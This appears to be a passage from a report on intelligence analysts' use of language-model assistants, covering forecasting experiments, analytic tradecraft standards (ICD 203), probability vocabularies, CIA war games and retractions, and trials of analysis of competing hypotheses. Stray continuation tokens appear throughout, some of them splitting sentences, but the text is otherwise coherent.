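The researchers measured each forecast's error as its distance from the real figure. To combine questions with different units, they divided the errors by a measure of how widely the control group's errors varied. People did about equally well with the two assistants, although the biased one was designed to mislead them. The average error was 0.89 for the control group, 0.68 with the superforecaster assistant and 0.64 with the biased one.

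One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, strongly affected this comparison. Without it, the superforecaster assistant reduced error by 41 percent and the biased assistant by 29 percent. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The biased assistant's success is puzzling because its own forecasts were very inaccurate. When asked directly, it gave a figure for refugees and migrants that was nearly six times the real one. For three of the questions, the table compares the assistants' errors with the average errors of the people who used them. The last three columns use the researchers' common scale, on which lower is better.

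| Question | Superforecaster assistant's own error | Biased assistant's own error | Users: control | Users: superforecaster | Users: biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees and migrants | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Dollar–rouble rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

People with the biased assistant clearly did not just copy it. On the number of flights, it seems to have helped many of them avoid wild guesses. On the two questions closest to geopolitics, it gave them no real advantage over the control group, and on the exchange rate they did slightly worse, though the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

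Most members of the public don't know roughly how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even a poor estimate can help them. An analyst who has followed a country for years already knows the rough size of most figures and would gain less from the same assistant. The researchers discarded the most extreme 5 percent of errors at each end because a few huge ones would otherwise have dominated the averages. That was reasonable for comparing typical users, but it may have removed some of the people who followed the worst advice. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how people would have done alone.

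Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether a shared assistant would make forecasts alike, which would make combining them less useful. They found no consistent evidence that it did. An agency should still be cautious, because analysts in one office would put the same question to the same model far more than six times.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a later test of models without human users, found no detectable benefit from telling a model to act as a superforecaster. If that was also true in 2023, the superforecaster instructions may have added little, and most of the difference between the two assistants would come from the instructions that made one of them worse.

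### Why self-reported effort is weaker evidence

Surveys can reach people in real jobs, which most experiments don't. In 2025, Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who mainly work with information) about generative AI and critical thinking. The workers reported that generative AI reduced their mental effort. Coscia and Endert cite the survey in *VisPile* (2025) as a sign that these tools may affect how experts think.

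An analyst who skips 150 irrelevant articles saves effort and loses nothing, so less effort isn't necessarily a problem. The harm comes from commission and omission errors, which a survey of effort can't detect. Respondents may also not notice that they have stopped checking. An experiment that records choices, like Shaw and Nave's, avoids both problems.

Stated trust can also be a poor guide to behaviour, as in the West Point study. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links a model's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. The sample is too small to rule out a modest change, but a survey of trust alone would have suggested that the interface had worked.

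In another study, 67 people spent four weeks judging whether news items were real. According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, they were 21 percent more accurate with a chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points, and about a quarter felt they were improving even as they got worse. MIT News mentions no comparison group that worked without a chatbot throughout, so part of the decline could be due to boredom or harder items. If the decline is real, it matters to any agency that could lose its model suddenly, as several US agencies lost Claude in 2026.

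In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. A survey of analysts' trust in AI could therefore help an agency decide whose work to check more closely, but the agency couldn't use it to predict how many errors they would make.

### Intelligence analysts trying a document tool

Coscia and Endert watched six working US intelligence analysts use VisPile, a tool that groups documents into piles and runs a language model on them. Each analyst spent an hour with 845 fictional news reports about a kidnapping on an invented island. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its errors are a poor guide to how often a new model would fail, but the analysts' reactions are more informative.

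The six participants mostly tried the features that let them avoid reading. One said approvingly, "There's a lot of features for not reading documents." All six were concerned about trust, and most needed time before they relied on the tool. One took everything "with a grain of salt" at first and then read more. Another trusted the model to find information in a large collection better than a person could, and preferred to start from its output.

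One analyst knew that the documents contained the answer to a question and used another feature to find it when the model didn't provide it. Had the analyst not known the answer was there, the model's failure would probably have led to an omission error. The analyst also described being unable to tell, when the model gave no answer, whether the documents lacked the information or the model had failed to find it.

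Three analysts checked the model's text with a button that linked each sentence to the most similar sentence in the documents. The button is useful, but the linked sentence may not support the claim. For example, a false claim that a suspect met the police on Tuesday could link to a sentence saying they met on Thursday, and a hurried analyst might take the link as confirmation.

### The CIA's war game

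The CIA's own account of people working with AI assistants is more enthusiastic. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a war game that the agency ran in April 2025 with In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence. Six people planned a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with help from GPT-4o. They could choose assistants with different dispositions, such as a "Pacifist" that favored the least aggressive option and an "Aggressor" that favored the most aggressive one.

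Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six people answered, because three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for the experience is also possible with four whole-number ratings but not with six.

More importantly, Brennan and colleagues report no check of whether the assistants were accurate. Checking would have been difficult, because the game mixed real events with countries under invented names, and the researchers welcomed the model's ability to make up plausible details about them. Only one player, the one with the most experience writing prompts, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. The other five often used the answers without asking where they came from. This may have been sensible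 in a game with invented facts, but it would be a bad habit in real analysis.

In earlier tests, the answers of a small open model, Mistral 7B, often leaned toward diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character should have preferred something else. Harsher options were underrepresented, which a user would find harder to notice than a refusal or an obvious error. Brennan and colleagues found the problem less pronounced in GPT-3.5. An analyst who asked a model with this tendency what a hostile government might do next could underestimate the chance of an attack.

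NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs training exercises, held its first AI-enabled war game in November 2025 to gather evidence on how well people and AI work together. Its announcement, *From Strategy to Code* (2025), gives no results.

### Whose behaviour these studies measured

Of these studies, only Coscia and Endert's clearly involved serving intelligence analysts (six of them) working with a language model. The seven experts in the deepCOM trial were experienced military analysts, but they worked without the AI functions. Brennan and colleagues don't specify how many of their players were intelligence officers.

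| Study | Participants | Did it measure acceptance of wrong model output? |
|---|---|---|
| Nitzl and colleagues | 29 soldiers studying intelligence | No, although the tool gave two known wrong answers |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people from a university laboratory's pool and online | Yes, on logic puzzles |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 991 people recruited online | Only indirectly, through forecast errors |
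| Lee and colleagues' survey | 319 knowledge workers | No |
| Coscia and Endert | 6 US intelligence analysts | No |
| Brennan and colleagues | 6 war-game players | No |

None of these studies measured how often wrong model output ends up in finished intelligence. Colleagues and editors normally review an analyst's draft, and they might catch a false claim the analyst accepted. They might also miss it, especially if they used the same model to check the draft. An agency could measure this by giving serving analysts an archived case, planting a few known errors in the model's answers, and counting how many remained in the analysts' reports after review.

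## Checking model output against analytic standards

A draft has to meet ICD 203 whether an analyst or a model wrote its first version. Four of the requirements seem especially easy for a model to break: describing sources, expressing uncertainty, separating information from judgment, and assessing alternatives. ODNI applies these requirements to finished products rather than to a chatbot's replies, so a bad reply does no damage until an analyst relies on it. But the reply is the best place to look for faults, because a claim is harder to trace once it is in a polished draft.

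### What a compliant answer needs

McMahon, himself a senior US intelligence analyst, turned two of the standards into criteria for AI tools. To keep information apart from judgment, a tool has to:

- cite source documents, so that the analyst can check the originals and recreate the finding;
- show what it took directly from a source, for example with quotation marks;
- be able to report facts without labels that add meaning;
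- explain any characterisation it does make, and cite the basis for it;
- keep its assumptions consistent, and revise them when new information arrives;
- follow the requested format and reach a plausible judgment.

In his example, a surveillance team following an espionage suspect reports that the suspect ran red lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A tool that writes only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced these facts with an interpretation. It may add that the driving could be an attempt to shake off surveillance, but it should cite a source that describes such behaviour, so that the analyst can judge whether it applies. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

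The tool has to offer a plausible alternative explanation, support it to the same standard as the main judgment, and explain why it is less convincing. For example, the suspect may just have been lost, and the tool should cite any evidence against that.

McMahon meant these criteria for an experiment, and he reported no results. The plausibility criterion will catch few wrong answers from a fluent model, because they are usually plausible. The criterion of recreating a finding is also difficult to meet when the same prompt can produce different answers. Tracing each claim to a source is more useful to an analyst than getting the same reply twice.

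A separate ODNI directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires products to carry citations. It also tells analysts to describe what affects a source's quality and credibility, and strongly encourages a summary of the source base. According to Federal News Network, a standard that ODNI signed in December 2024 extends the citation rules to open-source and commercial data, including AI-powered services. A model can easily produce a citation, but describing the source is harder because it requires knowing whether the person witnessed what they reported and had a reason to lie, and the model can only guess if the documents don't contain this information.

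The table shows how a bad reply could lead an analyst to break each standard.

| Standard | Refusal or deflection | Confident error |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The reply points to no evidence, so the analyst may think there is none | The model cites a real document that doesn't support the claim, or invents one |
| Uncertainty | The model writes that something "could" happen, with no probability | The model writes "almost certainly" with no basis |
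| Information and judgment | General remarks replace the reported facts | An inference appears as a reported fact |
| Alternatives | The model explains an exercise in detail but won't work through an attack | The model gives one explanation and ignores the others |

### Probability terms in the US and Britain

Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early analytic practice, explains in *Words of Estimative Probability* why agencies need a fixed vocabulary. A 1951 estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent later found that the colleagues who had approved this phrase took it to mean odds ranging from 20 to 80 percent.

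ODNI now gives analysts two interchangeable sets of terms but strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, has a similar scale. The British ranges below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and most of their limits are approximate.

| US terms | US range (%) | British term | British range (%) |
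|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5 | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5 |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20 | Highly unlikely | 10–20 |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45 | Unlikely | 25–35 |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55 | Realistic possibility | 40 to below 50 |
| Likely; probable | 55–80 | Likely or probable | 55–75 |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95 | Highly likely | 80–90 |
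| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99 | Almost certain | 95 to below 100 |

Adjacent ranges on the US scale share an endpoint, so a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British scale leaves gaps between ranges and has no term for an exactly even chance. The two scales differ most just below 50 percent. A 42 percent chance of attack is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more alarming. A model trained on both countries' documents, and on ordinary writing that follows neither scale, may use a term in a way that matches neither. An analyst should therefore tell the model which scale to use and ask for a number as well as a term.

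Even then, the number may be wrong. A language model calculates the probability of the next word, not of an attack. It may write "likely" because that word is common in similar sentences. Training could bring its wording closer to its accuracy, but isn't guaranteed to.

An agency can check whether a model uses "likely" as ODNI intends by counting how many of the judgments the model called "likely" came true. The share should be between 55 and 80 percent. If 20 out of 50 came true, the share would be 40 percent. With so few judgments, the margin of error is about 14 points, so this result would only just show that the model was misusing the word. For rare events such as invasions, an agency might wait decades for enough cases.

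A model's statements of confidence need a separate check. PHIA has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after assessing the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. A model may write "high confidence" without having assessed any of these.

Human analysts don't always follow the scales either. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst, reports that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the writer worked on used ICD 203's framework. The writer proposes four ranges instead of seven, because analysts can't forecast human behaviour to within five points. Wider ranges would be easier to use but less informative. The writer also suggests asking a model for a probability and comparing it with the analyst's original finding. It is sensible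 for the analyst to decide first, since people may then rely less on wrong advice.

### A model's paragraph, corrected

Suppose an analyst gives a model the file on the border build-up. The file holds satellite images of three brigades with tanks and a field hospital, an intercepted order cancelling leave, and a report that the hospital has received fresh blood. It also holds a source's secondhand account of a meeting at which commanders discussed possible dates for an attack, and the ministry's press release about an exercise. The neighbour has received no demands. The model writes this invented paragraph:

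> We assess with high confidence that an attack this month is very likely. The army has moved four brigades to the border in an aggressive posture and stopped all leave. Sources confirm that commanders have set a date. The exercise announced by the ministry is a cover story.

It is clear, puts the main message first and has at least seven faults.

| Model's wording | Fault | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
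| "with high confidence that an attack this month is very likely" | Puts confidence and likelihood in one sentence, which ODNI forbids, and explains neither | "An attack this month is likely. Our confidence is low because the only report of planning for an attack is secondhand." |
| "four brigades" | Wrong number | "Satellite images show three brigades near the border." |
| "in an aggressive posture" | Characterises the facts without a basis | "They have tanks and a field hospital." |
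| "has stopped all leave" | Omits the source and treats an order as carried out | "An intercepted order cancelled leave." |
| "Sources confirm that commanders have set a date" | Turns one secondhand source into several, and a discussion into a decision | "A source with secondhand knowledge reported that commanders discussed possible dates." |
| "is a cover story" | States a judgment as fact and dismisses the alternatives | "The ministry has announced an exercise. The tanks and cancelled leave fit one, but the fresh blood counts against it. A bluff is possible, though the army's government has made no demands." |
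| No indicators | Doesn't explain what would change the judgment | "The arrival of bridging equipment would make an attack more likely." |

These faults need different kinds of checking. Software could find a sentence that combines confidence with likelihood, and it could flag "aggressive" for review, but a person has to look at the images to see that the brigade count is wrong. The change from "very likely" to "likely" is a new judgment about the evidence, and a second analyst might reasonably choose "roughly even chance". The corrected paragraph could still be wrong about the attack, because following the standards doesn't guarantee accuracy.

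A deflection might need fewer corrections. Suppose the model had written, "Troop movements near borders can have many causes, and the situation could escalate." That sentence contains no invented sources, exaggerated evidence or mixed terms, but it is useless to an official deciding whether to put forces on alert. It avoids the difficult judgment that ICD 203 requires, and PHIA warns against words such as "might" that imply a judgment without making clear what it is. A checker that looked only for forbidden wording would rate the deflection above the flawed but more informative paragraph.

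### Whether anyone has measured compliance

The intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing have asked how to test a model against ICD 203, in a proposed research topic from the Air Force's Air University titled *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. They want to check that model-written summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to sources. They point out that models can invent sources and give different answers to identical prompts, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same.

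No published score appears to measure how well model output complies with analytic standards. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* cites a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, who had models classify the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60 percent of cases and DeepSeek in 53 percent. These figures are a poor substitute for a compliance score because they don't measure sourcing or uncertainty. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how often two human teams would agree.

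In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), experts rate model-written cybersecurity threat reports on criteria that include accuracy, clarity and source attribution, all of which overlap with ICD 203. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, describes what appears to be the same evaluation. In that evaluation, models could produce structured drafts at the earlier stages of the work, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions, such as who was behind an attack.

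The review also sets a demanding standard for verified intelligence: every claim is traceable, confidence is calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors and hostile content. None of the papers it covers shows a system fully meeting this standard, partly because few researchers try to show it. According to the review, they often treat drafting a report as equivalent to producing verified intelligence.

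On political independence, the Taiwan test that all six Chinese models failed is relevant evidence, although its designers weren't testing for ICD 203.

US agencies already have most of what they need for a direct test. ODNI requires each agency to review its products against the standards, and it issues rating criteria for those reviews. An agency could have reviewers rate reports written with and without a model, without telling them which reports were which. It could also check a sample of the claims against their sources, since a reviewer who reads only the finished text would miss a wrong brigade count.

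### Telling decision-makers that AI was used

Disclosing the use of AI can make readers too suspicious as well as more careful. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election threat using invented output from a machine-learning classifier.

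The officials questioned the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they normally question other sources. All were uncomfortable with models nobody could interpret and wanted other evidence to support the output. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause. Most saw its output as a reason to investigate further but not, by itself, as grounds for high-stakes action.

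This is useful evidence that senior officials don't simply defer to AI. But Hughes and colleagues didn't show a second group the same intelligence without the AI label, so we can't tell how much of the caution came from the label. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. And a classifier is easier to question than a well-written assessment whose conclusions came partly from a language model.

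The participants generally agreed that most finished products need only a statement that AI was used. If the AI played a minor part, such as helping to corroborate a source, even that statement might distract the reader. One interviewee worried that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. The case for disclosure is much stronger if an error in the AI's output would invalidate the whole assessment. Hughes and colleagues recommended that PHIA set a threshold, with technical details available on request. PHIA (2025) has since published its *Common Analytical Standards*, which require analysts to record their methods but do not mention AI.

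Hughes and colleagues also suggest combining a model's accuracy and past consistency into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would inform the analyst's own probability and confidence terms. This could work for a classifier that does one job, but it fits a general language model badly because the same model may be excellent at translating an intercepted order and poor at judging what it means.

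The US rule is stricter as written. Under ICD 505, ODNI requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can make exceptions for security and to protect sources and methods. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and it mostly exempts free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who uses a chatbot of this kind on open sources may therefore have no duty under ICD 505 to disclose that use, although the finished product would still have to meet ICD 203.

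### The dispute over reform

McMahon wants ICD 203 to specify who is responsible for the analysis. Under his proposed wording, analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ICD 505 has since met part of this demand by making staff responsible for AI-derived analysis, but it doesn't require them to reach their own judgment. McMahon's wording would still be hard to enforce, because an analyst who adopts a model's conclusion can usually explain it afterward, especially if the model supplied the explanation.

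Supporters of fuller disclosure want a record that others can inspect, in which analysts mark what AI contributed to a product and describe the prompts they used. They also want audit logs, and reviews that trace mistakes to AI-derived judgments. To keep everyone from reaching the same answer, they would have analysts use several models and keep human methods of challenge, such as devil's advocacy. ICD 505 already requires agencies to audit their AI systems periodically, but an audit of a system's performance wouldn't necessarily show how the system influenced a particular judgment.

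When a judgment turns out to be wrong, a prompt log could show whether the model made the mistake or the analyst asked a leading question. It would also show which questions the model refused. But McMahon identifies a serious limit: analysts may not know that AI sorted or selected the material before it reached them. A log also can't show what the analyst would have concluded without the model. Recording the analyst's own view before the model replies would help with that, but it would take some time.

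Other reformers think the bigger danger is slowness. In *Software-Defined Intelligence* (2026), Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete without radical change. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes teams of people and AI systems that update their findings as new intelligence arrives. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further, arguing that AI allows agencies to replace the traditional production cycle altogether. The Cipher Brief opinion piece that calls for extending ICD 203 to prompts and model choice also recommends that agencies build the standards into AI tools, which could test competing hypotheses on a much larger scale than analysts can.

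Speed and disclosure are compatible up to a point, because software can record prompts and sources automatically. Speed is harder to reconcile with checking. Hughes and colleagues note that checking AI output by hand could use up all the time the tool saves. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that platforms that reward speed gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, usually without causing an immediate error. If that is right, an agency could see few early mistakes from a faster process and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

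Automation is easiest to justify for checks with clear answers, such as whether a quotation appears in its source. Using it to test hypotheses at scale is more doubtful, because a model may generate fifty explanations, forty-five of which the analyst must dismiss, and still omit the right one. Whether structured techniques improve accuracy without AI is a separate question.

### The CIA's retracted products

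Some standards are hard to automate because experienced reviewers disagree about what they require. On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantively revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by Deputy Director Michael Ellis reached the same conclusion. The CIA said the products fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations.

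The CIA released three of them in redacted form. They concern women's role in white extremist recruitment (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020). The oldest is dated 14 January 2015, twelve days after the current version of ICD 203 took effect. CIA reviewers therefore presumably judged all three acceptable under essentially the same text that their successors later used to reject them.

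The CIA's announcement doesn't specify which passages broke which standards, so it can't settle who was right. Ratcliffe presents the retractions as a defence of objectivity. But the president appoints the advisory board's members, which makes the board an awkward judge of political independence. An agency also has its own reasons to defend its past work. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that intelligence staff are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. If so, analysts may start to avoid the difficult judgments that ICD 203 requires.

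The disagreement also affects the CIA's plan for AI assistants that compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Developers would need examples of good and bad reports to build and test such an assistant, and at least some of the 19 products were reclassified from good to bad in February 2026. The assistant could still catch a missing citation or a misused probability term, but its assessments of objectivity and political independence would probably reproduce the views of the reviewers who chose its examples.

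## Tests of methods for reducing bias

Intelligence agencies were trying to reduce analysts' errors long before language models existed. Their best-known method, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), has improved accuracy little or not at all in controlled trials, though it may have other uses. There is even less evidence that directly shows how to stop analysts from relying too much on a language model.

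### How the established methods work

Intelligence agencies usually explain analysts' errors by drawing on Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA-published collection of articles from 1978 to 1986. It covers biases in weighing evidence, explaining causes, estimating probabilities and judging reports in hindsight. Heuer was especially concerned about confirmation bias, in which analysts accept an explanation because some evidence supports it and then keep believing it after that evidence turns out to be unreliable.

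Richards Heuer proposed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to reduce bias. The analyst uses a grid to score how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that doesn't help to choose between the explanations. The analyst then adds up only the negative scores to find the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, reports the conclusion and names indicators to watch for.

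This is how an analyst might score four facts about the border build-up:

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks near the border | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Fresh blood at the field hospital | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| No demands on the neighbour | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| No bridging equipment | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−2** | **−1** | **−1** |
| Total of all scores | −1 | +2 | 0 |

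The exercise comes last, and the attack and the bluff tie. But the fresh blood strongly supports the attack and not the bluff, so an analyst who counted all the scores would put the attack clearly ahead. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object that ACH discards useful information this way. They suspect that it misapplies the principle from the philosophy of science that evidence can disprove a universal law but never prove it. Intelligence questions are rarely about universal laws, and a single fact rarely rules out an explanation such as an attack.

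In devil's advocacy, a colleague argues against the prevailing view so that the group has to re-examine its assumptions.

Agencies also rate the reports they receive. British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code for this purpose in the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its content. A report coded B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true. Officers should judge the source and the content separately, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour.

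### The main trial of ACH

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it, while the other half worked however they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four invented tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the local population. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, such as which languages he spoke, and they knew how common each feature was in each tribe.

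Unlike most intelligence problems, this one has a correct answer, which comes from Bayes' rule:

probability of a tribe, given the facts ∝ tribe's share of the population × probability of those facts in that tribe

If the 12 features are independent of one another, the man has a 46 percent chance of belonging to the Conda tribe, 31 percent for the Dengo, 15 percent for the Bango and 8 percent for the Acanda.

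The ACH group's estimates were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the trial doesn't show that ACH makes analysts less accurate, but there was no sign that it helped. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33 points. Both groups' probabilities added up to far more than 100 percent, averaging 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without.

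ACH did help analysts judge which facts were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the facts' actual usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use it. But this didn't make their estimates more accurate.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts to see how they reached their answers. In the ACH group, 9 of 25 (36 percent) chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of 24 (33 percent) in the other group and the 25 percent expected from guessing.

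Most of the ACH group hadn't followed the method. Five of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as they had been taught, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their revised matrix. Twenty ended with at least two tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 analysts in the other group who ranked all four tribes.

The ACH group also mostly ignored the sizes of the tribes. Only 3 analysts in the group used them, compared with 13 of the 25 without ACH. The 12 facts alone narrowly favour the Acanda, the smallest tribe, so an analyst who weighed every fact perfectly but forgot the tribes' sizes would have chosen wrongly. ACH has no step for considering how likely each explanation was to begin with. In the border case, an analyst could fill in the whole matrix without asking how often this army holds exercises and how often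 it attacks.

### Other trials and the defenders' reply

Other experiments also found little benefit from ACH. One tested the version that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches to analysts, using a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), law students investigated a suspect. Students with and without ACH both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias for ACH to reduce. Many of those taught ACH also didn't apply it properly.

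*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) reviews six experiments and concludes that ACH has little to no overall benefit and may do harm. It advises agencies not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel is one of its two authors, so it is not an independent check on the main trial.

Older results are more mixed. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes two experiments with military analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment with just 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no intelligence background.

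Supporters of ACH make several replies. Heuer called the method "proven" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, but he also recommended it for controversial issues because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list better teamwork and documented reasoning among the aims of structured techniques. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that these techniques make analysts spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives systematically. The trial with the four tribes did not measure whether ACH made an analyst's reasoning easier for a colleague to follow, so it does not refute much of this case.

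Artner and colleagues also reviewed a small sample of finished US intelligence products. Those that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications. This is weak evidence that the techniques widened the analysis, because analysts may choose them for subjects that already have many possible outcomes, or careful analysts may be more likely to use them.

The four-tribe task was also unusually tidy. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, and that they see no reason ACH would work better on those. That is a fair answer about the scoring, but the researchers gave the analysts all four possible answers, so the trial couldn't test what may be ACH's most useful step, helping people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed.

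Supporters could also point out that the trial didn't test ACH as Heuer designed it, because most of the ACH group broke the method's rules. But the trial did measure what analysts do after a half-day course, which an agency that sends them on one needs to know.

Agencies therefore have some reason to keep using the matrix as a record and as a prompt to consider alternatives, but they don't have good grounds for telling decision-makers that using ACH makes a judgment more accurate.

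### Correcting and averaging estimates

Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted the analysts' estimates afterward. They made each analyst's probabilities add up to 100 percent while changing them as little as possible. For example, estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so each falls by 5 points, to 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction reduced the average error from 23 to 15 points. Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, and averaging those of only two or three analysts achieved most of that further reduction.

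Someone who knew nothing and wrote 25 percent for every tribe would have been wrong by 13.5 points, slightly less than a typical analyst was even after correction. Averaging random numbers reduced their error by about as much as averaging the analysts' estimates did, because averages tend toward the middle. But averaging more analysts also improved the ranking of the tribes, which did not happen with random numbers, so the analysts' estimates contained some real information.

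The arithmetic takes seconds, but two or three analysts have to work on a question that one would normally handle. They also have to give numerical probabilities for a complete set of explanations, which analysts rarely do.

### Devil's advocacy and source ratings

The evidence on devil's advocacy is mixed. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily make people reconsider their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their existing views. A group may feel that it has dealt with objections once someone has voiced them. Other reviews are more favourable, but much of the research they cover was on group decisions outside intelligence analysis.

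Analysts can also challenge their own views. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people imagined how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. The exercise takes little time and can be done alone. Dhami and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a single session with a training game that gave players feedback on their own biases reduced confirmation bias for at least two months.

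Source ratings have a different problem. Officers don't seem to judge the two parts separately. In older research, they mostly gave matching codes such as A1, B2 and C3. An officer who trusts a source may assume that its report is true.

More recently, researchers showed various codes, without any reports, to 74 Canadian and British analysts and then to 175 members of the public. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Both groups considered both the letter and the number. When the two conflicted, neither group consistently gave one more weight, except that people relied more on the source when judging trustworthiness. The analysts' answers were broadly similar to the public's.

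The researchers also asked some questions twice to check whether people answered consistently. An earlier study had found that people were less consistent when a code's two parts conflicted, as in A5, which describes a reliable source with an improbable story. That result did not hold up under a different scoring rule. Participants were most consistent on codes with a moderate mismatch, such as A3. These results do not show whether the ratings improve analysts' judgments, because no group worked without them.

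### Whether a chatbot reduces people's own biases

A language model could itself be a way to reduce bias. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports tests of this idea by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT randomly assigned them to four groups:

- no chatbot;
- an optional chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash;
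- the same chatbot, which people had to message at least once before answering;
- a "reflective" chatbot, also compulsory, with instructions to ask questions and not give answers.

The first test covered sunk costs, which are money already spent that can't be recovered. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and were then offered a better one for free. Some had paid £300 or $300 for the original room, and others a tenth of that. The second test covered outcome bias, or judging a decision by how it turned out. Participants took the taxi route that was less often late, and some were told that their passenger had missed a flight. In the third test, BIT offered a cheap and an expensive magazine subscription. It also offered some people a decoy, which was a worse subscription at the same price as the expensive one.

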